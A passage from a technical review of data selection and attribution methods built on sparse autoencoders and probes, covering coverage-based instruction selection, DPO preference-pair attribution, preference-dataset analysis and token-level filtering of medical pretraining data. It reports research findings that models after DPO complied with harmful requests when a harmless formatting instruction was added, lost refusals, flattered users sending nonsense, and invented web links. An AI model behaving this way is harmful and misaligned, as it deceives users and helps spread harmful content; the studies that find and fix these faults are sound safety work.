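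They used this rule to select 3,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Alpaca and WizardLM, and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on them. The table shows accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times.

| Training examples | Alpaca | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 that add SAE features | 43.65% | 50.96% |
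| 3,000 with the longest instructions | 43.29% | 45.08% |
| 3,000 with dissimilar embeddings | 36.45% | 44.48% |
| 3,000 that add new topic tags written by a language model | 35.25% | 46.16% |
| Full dataset (52,000 or 70,000) | 48.68% | 52.04% |

The SAE method beat embeddings on both datasets, but on Alpaca it barely beat choosing the longest instructions. Length probably explains much of its success there, because the method starts with the longest instructions and the number of active features correlates with text length at 0.92. On WizardLM, its lead over the longest instructions was nearly six points with 3,000 examples but only half a point with 5,000. The comparison doesn't include a random subset, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improves on random selection. The paper's text also attributes the 50.96% score to a second SAE method, but the results table lists that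 method at 44.24%.

### Balancing coverage with quality

Keeping an example for one new feature ignores how strongly the feature is active and how many similar examples the subset already has. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, replace this yes-or-no test with diminishing returns. In simplified form, their method looks for the subset that maximises

*F* = Σⱼ *φ*(Σᵢ *ω*ᵢ *z*ⱼ(*i*))

Here *ω*ᵢ is a weight based on the quality of example *i*, and *φ* is a function that flattens as its input grows. If *φ* were the square root, an example of average quality with strength 1 on an uncovered feature would add 1 to the total. The same example would add only about 0.05 if the subset already had a total strength of 100 on that feature.

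The features come from a Matryoshka SAE with three nested dictionaries, trained on embeddings of whole conversations. Cui and colleagues link each narrow feature to up to four broader ones, so an example with the narrow feature also counts towards the broader ones. They choose the links by the share of the narrow feature's examples that also activate the broader feature. This measure favours large groups: in the six-reply table, both replies with exclamation marks also discuss essays, so exclamation marks would count as a kind of essay discussion.

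They selected 50,000 conversations from the 939,000 in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and trained three sizes of Qwen3. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks, giving equal weight to objective tests and tests scored on the quality of open-ended answers.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 50,000 | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 |
| QDIT (quality and embedding diversity) | 45.02 | 56.84 | 60.39 |
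| MIG (quality and language-model tags) | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 |
| H-MSAE | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 |
| All 939,000 | 44.68 | 57.15 | 56.51 |

H-MSAE beat random selection by 2.6 to 4.3 points and the embedding-based QDIT by 1.2 to 1.3. The 4.3-point gap may be exaggerated, because the 8B model trained on randomly selected data did unusually badly on school maths and general knowledge. Averaged over three training runs per model, H-MSAE beat MIG by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the three Qwen models and Mistral 7B. For Qwen3 8B, the gain over MIG in the table came entirely from open-ended answers, and MIG scored higher on the objective tests.

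Quality scores and length explain part of the improvement. The method limits how many conversations it takes from each length range, because its quality scorer tends to give short examples higher scores. In separate runs on the 1.7B model, the average fell from 46.79 to 45.07 when Cui and colleagues dropped both the quality weights and the length limits. They didn't test a version that kept these two and dropped the SAE features. The embeddings of the selected examples were only slightly more spread out than those of a random subset, with an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions they occupy) of 158 against 156. The difference in average quality was much larger, at 5.0 against 3.8.

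SAE coverage is still attractive because it is fast. Selecting the subset took 7 hours and 22 minutes on one GPU, compared with 36 hours and 34 minutes for MIG, which has a language model tag every conversation. Only five minutes of SAE coverage's time went to training and running the SAE. Without quality scoring, the method took about 3 hours and 20 minutes and still scored 60.54 on the 8B model, close to MIG's 60.63.

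### Selecting for the strongest features

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, take almost the opposite approach and look for examples that strongly express a dataset's most prominent features. They rank each feature by

mean strength × length of its decoder direction / entropy of its nonzero strengths

The entropy penalises features whose strength varies a lot. The method replaces the fifth of the top five features with a random one for variety, then selects the 100 examples with the highest average strength on the resulting five.

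With Qwen3 8B trained on Alpaca, the SAE method achieved a combined score of 20.51 for open-ended answers and benchmarks, compared with 18.55 for 100 random examples and 18.92 for the full dataset. Two methods without SAEs did better, at 21.73 and 22.61. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraChat, the SAE method came first, but its win rate on open-ended answers was only 0.95%, or about three wins in 300 prompts.

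The top four features were the same for both datasets, so they may describe chatbot conversations in general and do little to show what is distinctive about either one.

### Rotating common and rare features during training

A fixed subset can't cover everything, but the subset can change as training goes on. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, choose a new subset for every epoch (one round of training), mostly for image classifiers. They train an SAE on image embeddings and score each image *i* by

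*α* *C*(*i*) + (1 − *α*) *R*(*i*) − *λ* log(1 + *u*ᵢ)

*C*(*i*) is higher for images with common features, but gives less weight to features found in many classes. *R*(*i*) adds up 1/*n*ⱼ over the image's active features, where *n*ⱼ is the number of images with feature *j*. In the six-reply table, reply 1 would have an *R* of 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/2 = 1.2 and reply 3 an *R* of 0.2. The weight *α* falls during training, which shifts the selection from common features to rare ones. The last term lowers an image's score based on *u*ᵢ, the number of times training has already used it.

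On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 30% of the images in each epoch, then on all of them for the last 15% of epochs. It reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for a fixed random subset and 79.1% for the full dataset. Most of the gain over the fixed subset came from changing the subset, since random subsets redrawn every epoch reached 75.1%. An experiment that removed parts of the method also supports this. The full method reached 79.1%, while rotating which images were used, without any SAE features, reached 78.1%.

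On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the method reached 73.8% accuracy with 30% of the images per epoch, compared with 73.1% for full training. Random selection reached 66.7%, and K-center, which spreads its selection evenly over the embedding space, reached 48.8%. Zhou and colleagues ran more epochs on smaller subsets, so every method did the same amount of training and the gain in accuracy came with no saving in training time.

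Similar methods exist for reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards for its own answers. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, use SAE features to decide which problems to train on, in what order and in which batches. On a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, this raised average accuracy by 3.1% and reached the target accuracy in 42% fewer steps. *IRDS* (2026) chooses problems one at a time to maximise

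log det(*λI* + Σ *f*ᵢ*f*ᵢᵀ)

where *f*ᵢ is the feature vector of problem *i*. A problem adds little if its features point in directions that the chosen set already covers. Choosing the best addition at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible gain in this measure, though the guarantee doesn't extend to the trained model's accuracy.

### Harmful and missing features

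Selecting for coverage can undo a safety filter. If only a few replies flatter users about their poetry, a method that rewards rare features will favour those replies. The flattery team should therefore remove harmful examples first, or leave harmful features out of the coverage score.

Selection also can't supply a feature that the dataset lacks. *Less is Enough* (2026) looks for features that are relevant to the task but missing from the data, and has a language model write examples that activate them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does this for safety training. Its generated examples covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of examples drawn from existing safety data, or generated without targeting particular features, left many uncovered. Coverage is an easy test for this method, because the examples are written to activate those features and then checked to confirm that they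 do. In the flattery example, if the team's replies criticise only essays and code, the team could use the same approach to add honest criticism of poems.

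## Finding the preference pairs behind an unwanted behaviour

If the flattery team also trains its model on preference pairs, scoring each reply on its own is not enough, because a flattering reply encourages flattery when it is the accepted response and discourages it when it is the rejected one. A pair in which both replies flatter the user equally should have little effect on how much the model flatters.

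This follows from the way DPO works. Let *m* be the increase in the log-probability of the accepted response *y*⁺ since training began, minus the increase for the rejected response *y*⁻. The loss on the pair is −log *σ*(*βm*), where *σ*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)) and *β* is a constant. A training step then moves the weights along

*β* *σ*(−*βm*) (∇log *π*(*y*⁺) − ∇log *π*(*y*⁻))

where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to a response. At the start *m* is zero for every pair, so the factor in front is the same for all of them. The pairs differ only in the gap between the two gradients, and anything the two responses contribute equally cancels out.

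### Matching pairs to a change in behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, do the same subtraction with activations. Their reader model is the model as it was just before DPO. For a pair with prompt *x*, the pair vector is

*d* = *ā*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *ā*(*x*, *y*⁻)

where *ā* is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of the response. It resembles projection difference, with the rejected response in place of the model's own.

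The behaviour vector describes what changed during DPO. It needs a prompt *p* that the model answers differently before and after training. With *r*₀ as the old response and *r*₁ as the new one, both run through the model from before DPO, it is

*b* = *ā*(*p*, *r*₁) − *ā*(*p*, *r*₀)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, *b* · *d* / (‖*b*‖ ‖*d*‖). A high score means the pair pushes the model in the direction it moved, and a negative score means the pair pushes it the other way.

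In the invented example below, the first entry of an activation measures flattery and the second measures length. DPO has made the model's replies more flattering and longer, so *b* = (4, 3).

| Pair | Accepted | Rejected | Pair vector | Projection of accepted reply alone | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5) | (6, 1) | (0, 4) | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
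| 3 | (1, 3) | (5, 3) | (−4, 0) | 2.6 | −0.8 |

Scoring the accepted replies alone puts pair 3 above pair 2, although pair 3 rewards the plainer of its two replies. Cosine similarity puts pair 2 first and pair 3 last. Pair 1 still scores 0.6, even though its replies are equally flattering, because the behaviour vector includes length. Averaging behaviour vectors over prompts where the new response isn't always longer would reduce the effect of length. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the difference, so two nearly identical replies with the pair vector (0.02, 0) would score as high as pair 2.

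### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

Xiao and Aranguri tested the score on a fault in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the user added a harmless instruction such as a 50-word limit. The effect was much weaker on most prompts. On 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, the model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time after DPO and almost never before it. The larger OLMo 2 32B did so 25% of the time. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

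The preference dataset has 378,341 pairs. OLMo's developers collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

To build a probe for the fault, Xiao and Aranguri had a Grok model write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 responses to each from the model under study before and after DPO, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only after DPO and only with the instruction, and averaged their behaviour vectors. When they added the average vector to the pre-DPO model's activations at layer 20, harmful answers to requests with a formatting instruction rose from 0% to 29%. Answers to requests without one hardly changed, so the average vector is fairly specific to this fault.

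Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study, adds that this steering test used the same 120 prompts as the later retraining tests. Since the steering test determined the layer, the results may slightly favour the probe.

The web version also lists the pairs at both ends of the ranking. Four of the top five prompts are requests for crude or sexual comedy, and the fifth is for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In all five, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses. The bottom five show the reverse, though some of those requests are mild, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The probe therefore seems to rank pairs more by whether the accepted response complies than by how harmful the request is.

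### Removing pairs and swapping labels

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other rankings. The first used LESS, a gradient method adapted to DPO, with the same 150 requests as its target. For the second, a language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, scored the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and they ranked the pairs by the difference. For each ranking, they either removed the top pairs or swapped the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs, then repeated the DPO stage. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the 120 prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

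| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the dataset, cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the responses in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. These are the best results in the table for removal and for swapping.

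The judge and the gradient method did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs. With 12,000 swaps, the gradient method did best by a wide margin, and the probe did worse than random swaps. A team that plans to read the top few thousand pairs before deleting them would therefore do better to use a judge for the ranking.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become noisy for pairs less similar to the target, which would explain why the gradient method got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 removals. Variation between training runs could also explain it. Their error margins don't include this variation because they come from resampling the 120 prompts. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%.

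Swapping the labels in 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Reversed labels probably weaken much of what the model learns from DPO, including the unwanted behaviour. The benchmark results support this explanation.

| Training data for DPO | School maths (GSM8K) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Refusals of safe requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before DPO) | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
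| All pairs | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| Probe's top 30,000 removed | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Probe's top 30,000 swapped | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |
| Random 30,000 swapped | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |

Swapping labels lowered maths scores by about four points whether the pairs were random or chosen by the probe, so the damage seems to come from the number of reversed labels. Removing pairs did not harm maths or instruction following. Both swapping and removal made the model refuse slightly more safe requests, although for removal the increase is close to the margin of error. A team that wants to swap labels could limit the damage by first having a judge confirm that the rejected response is better.

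### Dropping whole source models

Some of the 20 source models supplied more than their share of the suspect pairs. The probe's top 3,000 includes about 0.8% of all pairs, but 1.87% of those whose accepted response came from InternLM-2.5-20B. Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair with a response from any of the four most over-represented models and trained again.

With the averaged probe, this lowered harmful answers from 7.63% to 2.33%. A variant of the probe compared each pair with all 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the highest similarity, which gave a slightly different set of four models. Dropping those models instead lowered the rate to 1.17%, nearly 85% below the original, with no loss in maths performance.

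That is the largest reduction in the study, but it came from the least selective filter. The four models wrote the accepted response in about 93,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset, and rejected responses in others. The judge and the gradient method each picked a different set of four models, and dropping those also lowered the rate to between 3.0% and 3.3%. Without a run that drops four models at random, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

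### What the ranking costs

Ranking all 378,341 pairs with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU, or $30 at the prices Xiao and Aranguri assume. The gradient method took 128 hours, or $320, and the judge cost $500.

The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. Sampling 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests from two models, with and without a formatting instruction, produces 3.2 million responses, and GPT-5-mini scored each one. Ranking the dataset with GPT-5-mini cost $500 for about 757,000 responses. At that rate, scoring 3.2 million would cost about $2,100, though shorter responses would cost less. The gradient method also has this cost because it depends on the same 150 requests, but the judge doesn't. So the probe is much cheaper only if a team already has prompts that trigger the behaviour, or can find them with less sampling.

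### Clustering prompts against pairs

The probe can be used only after someone has noticed the fault. To look for unknown faults, Xiao and Aranguri take random user prompts and random training pairs, compute a behaviour vector for each prompt and a pair vector for each pair, and fill a table with the cosine similarity between each behaviour vector and each pair vector. A clustering algorithm then reorders the rows and columns to put similar ones together. A block of high values links a group of prompts on which the model changed to a group of pairs that could have caused the change.

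In a random sample of 350 prompts and 350 pairs, one block linked general questions to pairs that reward bold headings, and another linked short greetings to pairs that reward wordy replies. Xiao and Aranguri confirmed both changes by sampling new responses. After DPO, the model used about six times as many bold markers, and its replies to greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. Similar blocks appeared in other random samples. On OLMo 3 7B, the method identified harmful role-play requests, for which the share of harmful answers had risen from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO.

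A third block in the OLMo 2 table linked harmful requests to pairs that reward compliance. The same requests had strongly negative similarity to another group of pairs, which reward refusal. The dataset thus encouraged both compliance and refusal, and the table doesn't show why the pairs rewarding compliance had the greater effect.

Small samples can also miss rare behaviours. If 0.1% of the pairs teach a behaviour, a sample of 350 pairs will usually contain none of them. A person still has to read each block and work out what its pairs have in common. The paper credits the method with finding the formatting fault, but in the web version Goodfire explains that the researchers first noticed it through the distinctive format of some prompts in the LMSYS collection. Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would find the fault again. The compliance block mixed these distinctively formatted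 prompts with ordinary harmful requests.

### Describing human preferences

These methods compare a model before and after DPO, so a team can look for the cause only after training. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines the pairs without running DPO on them, adapting the idea behind HypotheSAEs to preference data. The method subtracts the text embedding of one response from that of the other and trains a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model names the features, and the method discards those whose names fail a test on 300 other pairs.

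The features that remain describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. A dataset can't teach a preference about flattery if the two responses are always equally flattering. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, the pairs differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model was told to write four responses that express diverse values, and the pairs differ more in content, such as whether they raise environmental concerns. The team could run this check before paying anyone to label the pairs.

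With labels, the method also estimates which differences people reward. For each feature it fits

*P*(first response preferred) = *σ*(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*)

where *z* is the feature's strength and *ℓ* is the difference in word count, included because people often prefer longer responses. The table gives the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, when it has the property.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
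|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena's users vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators vote against compliance with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

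Across the seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned on the same choices. They also matched 60.4% of the explanations annotators wrote for their own choices, compared with 33.3% for features that weren't active on the pair. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. For the same reason, the method might detect effusive praise but miss a reply that agrees with a false claim.

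Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in LMArena and relabel them. The relabelling improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model ranks good responses above bad ones, so the result doesn't directly show what a chatbot trained on the relabelled pairs would write.

### Predicting what DPO will teach

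A preference in the labels may not change the model trained on them. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether this happens by using SAE features to predict the effects of a preference dataset, then training on it. They used Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on it, after first fine-tuning the model on OLMo 3's SFT data.

They begin by grouping features that tend to be active together, so that a concept split over several features counts as one. They also group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, without regard to which response won. For each pair and concept they then compute

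*u* = (features active in the accepted response − features active in the rejected response) / features in the concept

Suppose four features represent refusal. In a pair about weapons, one of them is active in the accepted response and three are active in the rejected one, so *u* is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. The prediction for a group of pairs is the average *u* inside the group minus the average outside it. If the average *u* for refusal is −0.4 in pairs about weapons and 0.1 in the other pairs, the prediction is −0.5, so the data discourages refusals on weapons in particular. The subtraction matters because accepted responses are often longer and activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

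A second version groups the pairs by prompt instead. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing requests for ordinary advice, even though the two would look the same in an overall count of refusals.

Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses from the models before and after DPO and measured how much each concept had changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes (*R*² = 0.9) for the first version and 58% for the version that groups by prompt. They attribute the lower figure partly to the small size of many prompt groups, which each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

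The 90% is impressive, but the test was narrow. The prompts for the sampled responses came from Dolci, so the test doesn't show how well the predictions hold for other prompts. The same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements, so any concept it misses would be absent from both.

Tests that don't depend on the SAE confirmed some of the predictions. The first version found pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model complied more often on standard safety benchmarks. The second version found pairs that reward web links in answers to sensitive questions. After DPO, the model produced more links, nearly all of them invented. It also became more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour developers would be unlikely to test for.

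The prediction most relevant to the flattery team was about physics. DPO made the model more likely to praise users who sent profound-sounding nonsense about the subject. A team that relied on general sycophancy tests would have missed this, because the model's scores on them were already high after SFT and DPO barely changed them.

Knowing the cause didn't always provide a cure. The most reliable fix for the lost refusals was reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward during training:

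*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* *s*(*x*, *y*)

Reversing the sign rewards the concept instead. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning a behaviour from the data, while a larger *λ* can push the model further than the data would. For the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the physics flattery, the best fixes helped on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for the invented links.

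### Who has checked the predictions

*Predictive Data Debugging* is Goodfire's announcement of the same work by Bhalla and colleagues, with the same dataset, examples and *R*² of 0.9. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a commercial platform, and the announcement is more optimistic than the paper in places. It says that training on a "debugged dataset" improved both safety and performance, but in the paper the consistent gains came from reward shaping, which changes the training objective.

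The announcement also presents a test with goblins as proof that the method can find and fix a known fault. The researchers rewrote responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned them in about half of its answers. According to the paper, they built a direction for this trait from separate examples made for the purpose, so the experiment tests whether the method can fix a fault but not whether it can find one.

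Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, also published an account of the work that quotes two of the researchers. The account explains how open data and checkpoints made the experiments possible, but it doesn't report any attempt to repeat them. It describes the predictions as being about OLMo, although the *R*² figures come from a Llama model trained on OLMo's data. The loss of refusals also appeared in OLMo models.

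In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a separate group (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measured which values OLMo 3 7B expresses at each stage of training. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO, which agrees with the loss of safety that Bhalla and colleagues found. The group predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, using dot products between activation differences on the preference pairs and a direction for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, which shows that a simpler method without an SAE can also make useful predictions. But if many of the values rise and fall with the model's willingness to refuse, correctly predicting the change in that willingness could account for much of the correlation.

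## Filtering pretraining documents and tokens by topic

The flattery team can run a large reader model over 100,000 replies, but labelling a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens this way can take more compute than training on it. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Running Gemma 2 9B over a corpus therefore takes about 18 billion operations per token, not counting the SAE, while training a model with 1.8 billion parameters takes about 11 billion.

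In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) run the SAE on only a small sample. They train a much smaller classifier to reproduce the SAE's labels, then run that classifier over the whole corpus. The classifier needs about 0.9 billion operations per token. That is 8% of the compute for training a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and would be about 0.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

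They chose to remove medical knowledge and tried to preserve everything else, including biology. A developer would more likely want to remove knowledge such as how to make a bioweapon, but models small enough to train many times learn too little about such subjects for filtering to make a measurable difference. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

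### From SAE features to token labels

Rathi and Radford used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. One language model named the features and another sorted the names into medical and non-medical. After dropping features whose names scored below 0.9 on an automated test, they had 600 medical features.

A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their mean strength. The rule requires two because a broad health feature can also activate on biochemistry. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature is active, and this repeats until no labels change. The table shows invented values for a short sentence.

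| Token | Medical features far above their mean | Any medical feature active | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | No | Not medical |
| them | 0 | No | Not medical |
| insert | 0 | Yes | Medical, after the second round |
| the | 0 | Yes | Medical, after the first round |
| catheter | 3 | Yes | Medical from the start |
| before | 0 | No | Not medical |
| lunch | 1 | Yes | Not medical |

The spreading step labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just its last word. "Lunch" stays unlabelled because only one feature is far above its mean and the token next to it isn't medical. Rathi and Radford chose these rules mostly by inspecting the resulting labels.

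### Training a small classifier on the labels

The training documents were about three-quarters academic and reference texts and one-quarter web pages. Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from these documents.

The probe needs context from both sides of a token. "Virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words that show which may come later, but an ordinary language model's activation at a token reflects only the text up to that point. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left, and joined their activations at each token. The table gives F1 scores on web pages for probes that use activations from different models.

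| Reader model | F1 |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| A model like RoBERTa with 65 million parameters, trained on educational web pages | 0.834 |
| Two models of 61 million parameters, reading in opposite directions | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half the training text from medical papers | 0.877 |
| Two models of 113 million parameters | 0.885 |
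| Two models of 224 million parameters | 0.894 |

Adding medical papers raised the score on the mostly academic validation data but slightly lowered it on web pages. The F1 of 0.894 measures agreement with the SAE's labels, which are noisy, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would agree with the probe. Still, when Rathi and Radford set every classifier to remove exactly 20% of tokens, the classifiers with better scores made better filters.

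### Two ways to filter a token

The simpler method, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. With *m*ₜ = 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, training minimises

−Σ (1 − *m*ₜ) log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The second method, removal, uses the same loss but also replaces every medical token in the text with a placeholder. Suppose the text is "insert the catheter gently" and the first three words are medical. With masking, the model still learns to predict "gently" from those words, so it may learn something about catheters, whereas removal gives it only three placeholders to predict from. Removal keeps the medical words from the model entirely but leaves gaps in the text.

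### Tokens compared with documents

For comparison, Rathi and Radford built a document filter by training a probe on the same pair of small models to reproduce Claude Sonnet 4's labels for whole documents. They trained 521-million-parameter models, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When a token-filtered model and a document-filtered model did equally badly on medical text, the token-filtered model did better on biology text.

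This is probably because medical tokens are spread widely. Only about 23% of documents contained none, so a document filter has to let many medical tokens through or discard much other text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the SAE labels.

The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other subjects. The two methods differed more on open-ended health questions. A judge rated the token-filtered models' answers as less correct than the unfiltered model's, by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and as up to 20 in another. One of these models said that bullying, peer pressure and social media cause botulism. Document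 filtering also made answers worse, but by less.

A developer may still want to control how a filtered model responds to questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused health and ordinary questions at similar rates. Removal may make refusal easier to learn because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. However, probes on token-filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to set different rules for the two.

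### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

For the largest model, removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 on medical text, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate this, Rathi and Radford take the filtered model's loss on medical text and find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

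These models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute would therefore be about 84 times smaller. By this measure, the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters.

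The slowdown grew with model size throughout the series, which ran from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The exact figure of 7,000 is less well supported than this trend. The smallest model used only about 900 times less compute than the largest, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the sizes tested.

Starting loss masking 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters.

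Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it would be to teach the models medicine later, which the slowdown doesn't measure. They fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its representations of a subject. At the largest size, token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many.

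### Filtering with noisy labels

Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Before any flipping, the classifier disagreed with the SAE labels on about 11% of tokens. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect.

Lowering the threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. It also hides more harmless text, but in these experiments larger models could use the remaining text to recover much of what they lost on other subjects. Aggressive filtering still made them somewhat worse at everything.

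In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token received the label of the document or sentence it was in. Probes trained on these coarse labels made only slightly worse filters than probes trained on SAE labels, although the gap widened as the models grew. A team without a suitable SAE could therefore start with labels from a language model.

Rathi and Radford also found that a token probe could be more accurate than the weaker probe that labelled its training data. They trained the first probe on a pair of models with 13 million parameters, used it to label new text, and trained a second probe on the 224-million-parameter pair with those labels. When they repeated this with whole documents instead of tokens, the second classifier was worse than the first.

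### Document filters built on text embeddings

FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages on which Rathi and Radford trained their models, was itself filtered with a small classifier trained on a large model's labels. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B Instruct score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted the model to add points criterion by criterion, and to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour technical pages such as research abstracts.

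They then fitted a linear regression, in effect a linear probe, to text embeddings of 410,000 of these pages, leaving the embedding model unchanged, and used the rest for validation. They rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept pages scoring at least 3. This retained 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

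Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $15,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of the filtered data scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for models trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

The classifier is much better at telling whether a page scores above or below the threshold of 3 than at predicting its exact score. Its F1 was 0.82 on the first task, but *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) cites an average F1 of only 0.50 across the individual scores. An Arabic version reached 0.48 with about a fifth as many labelled pages.

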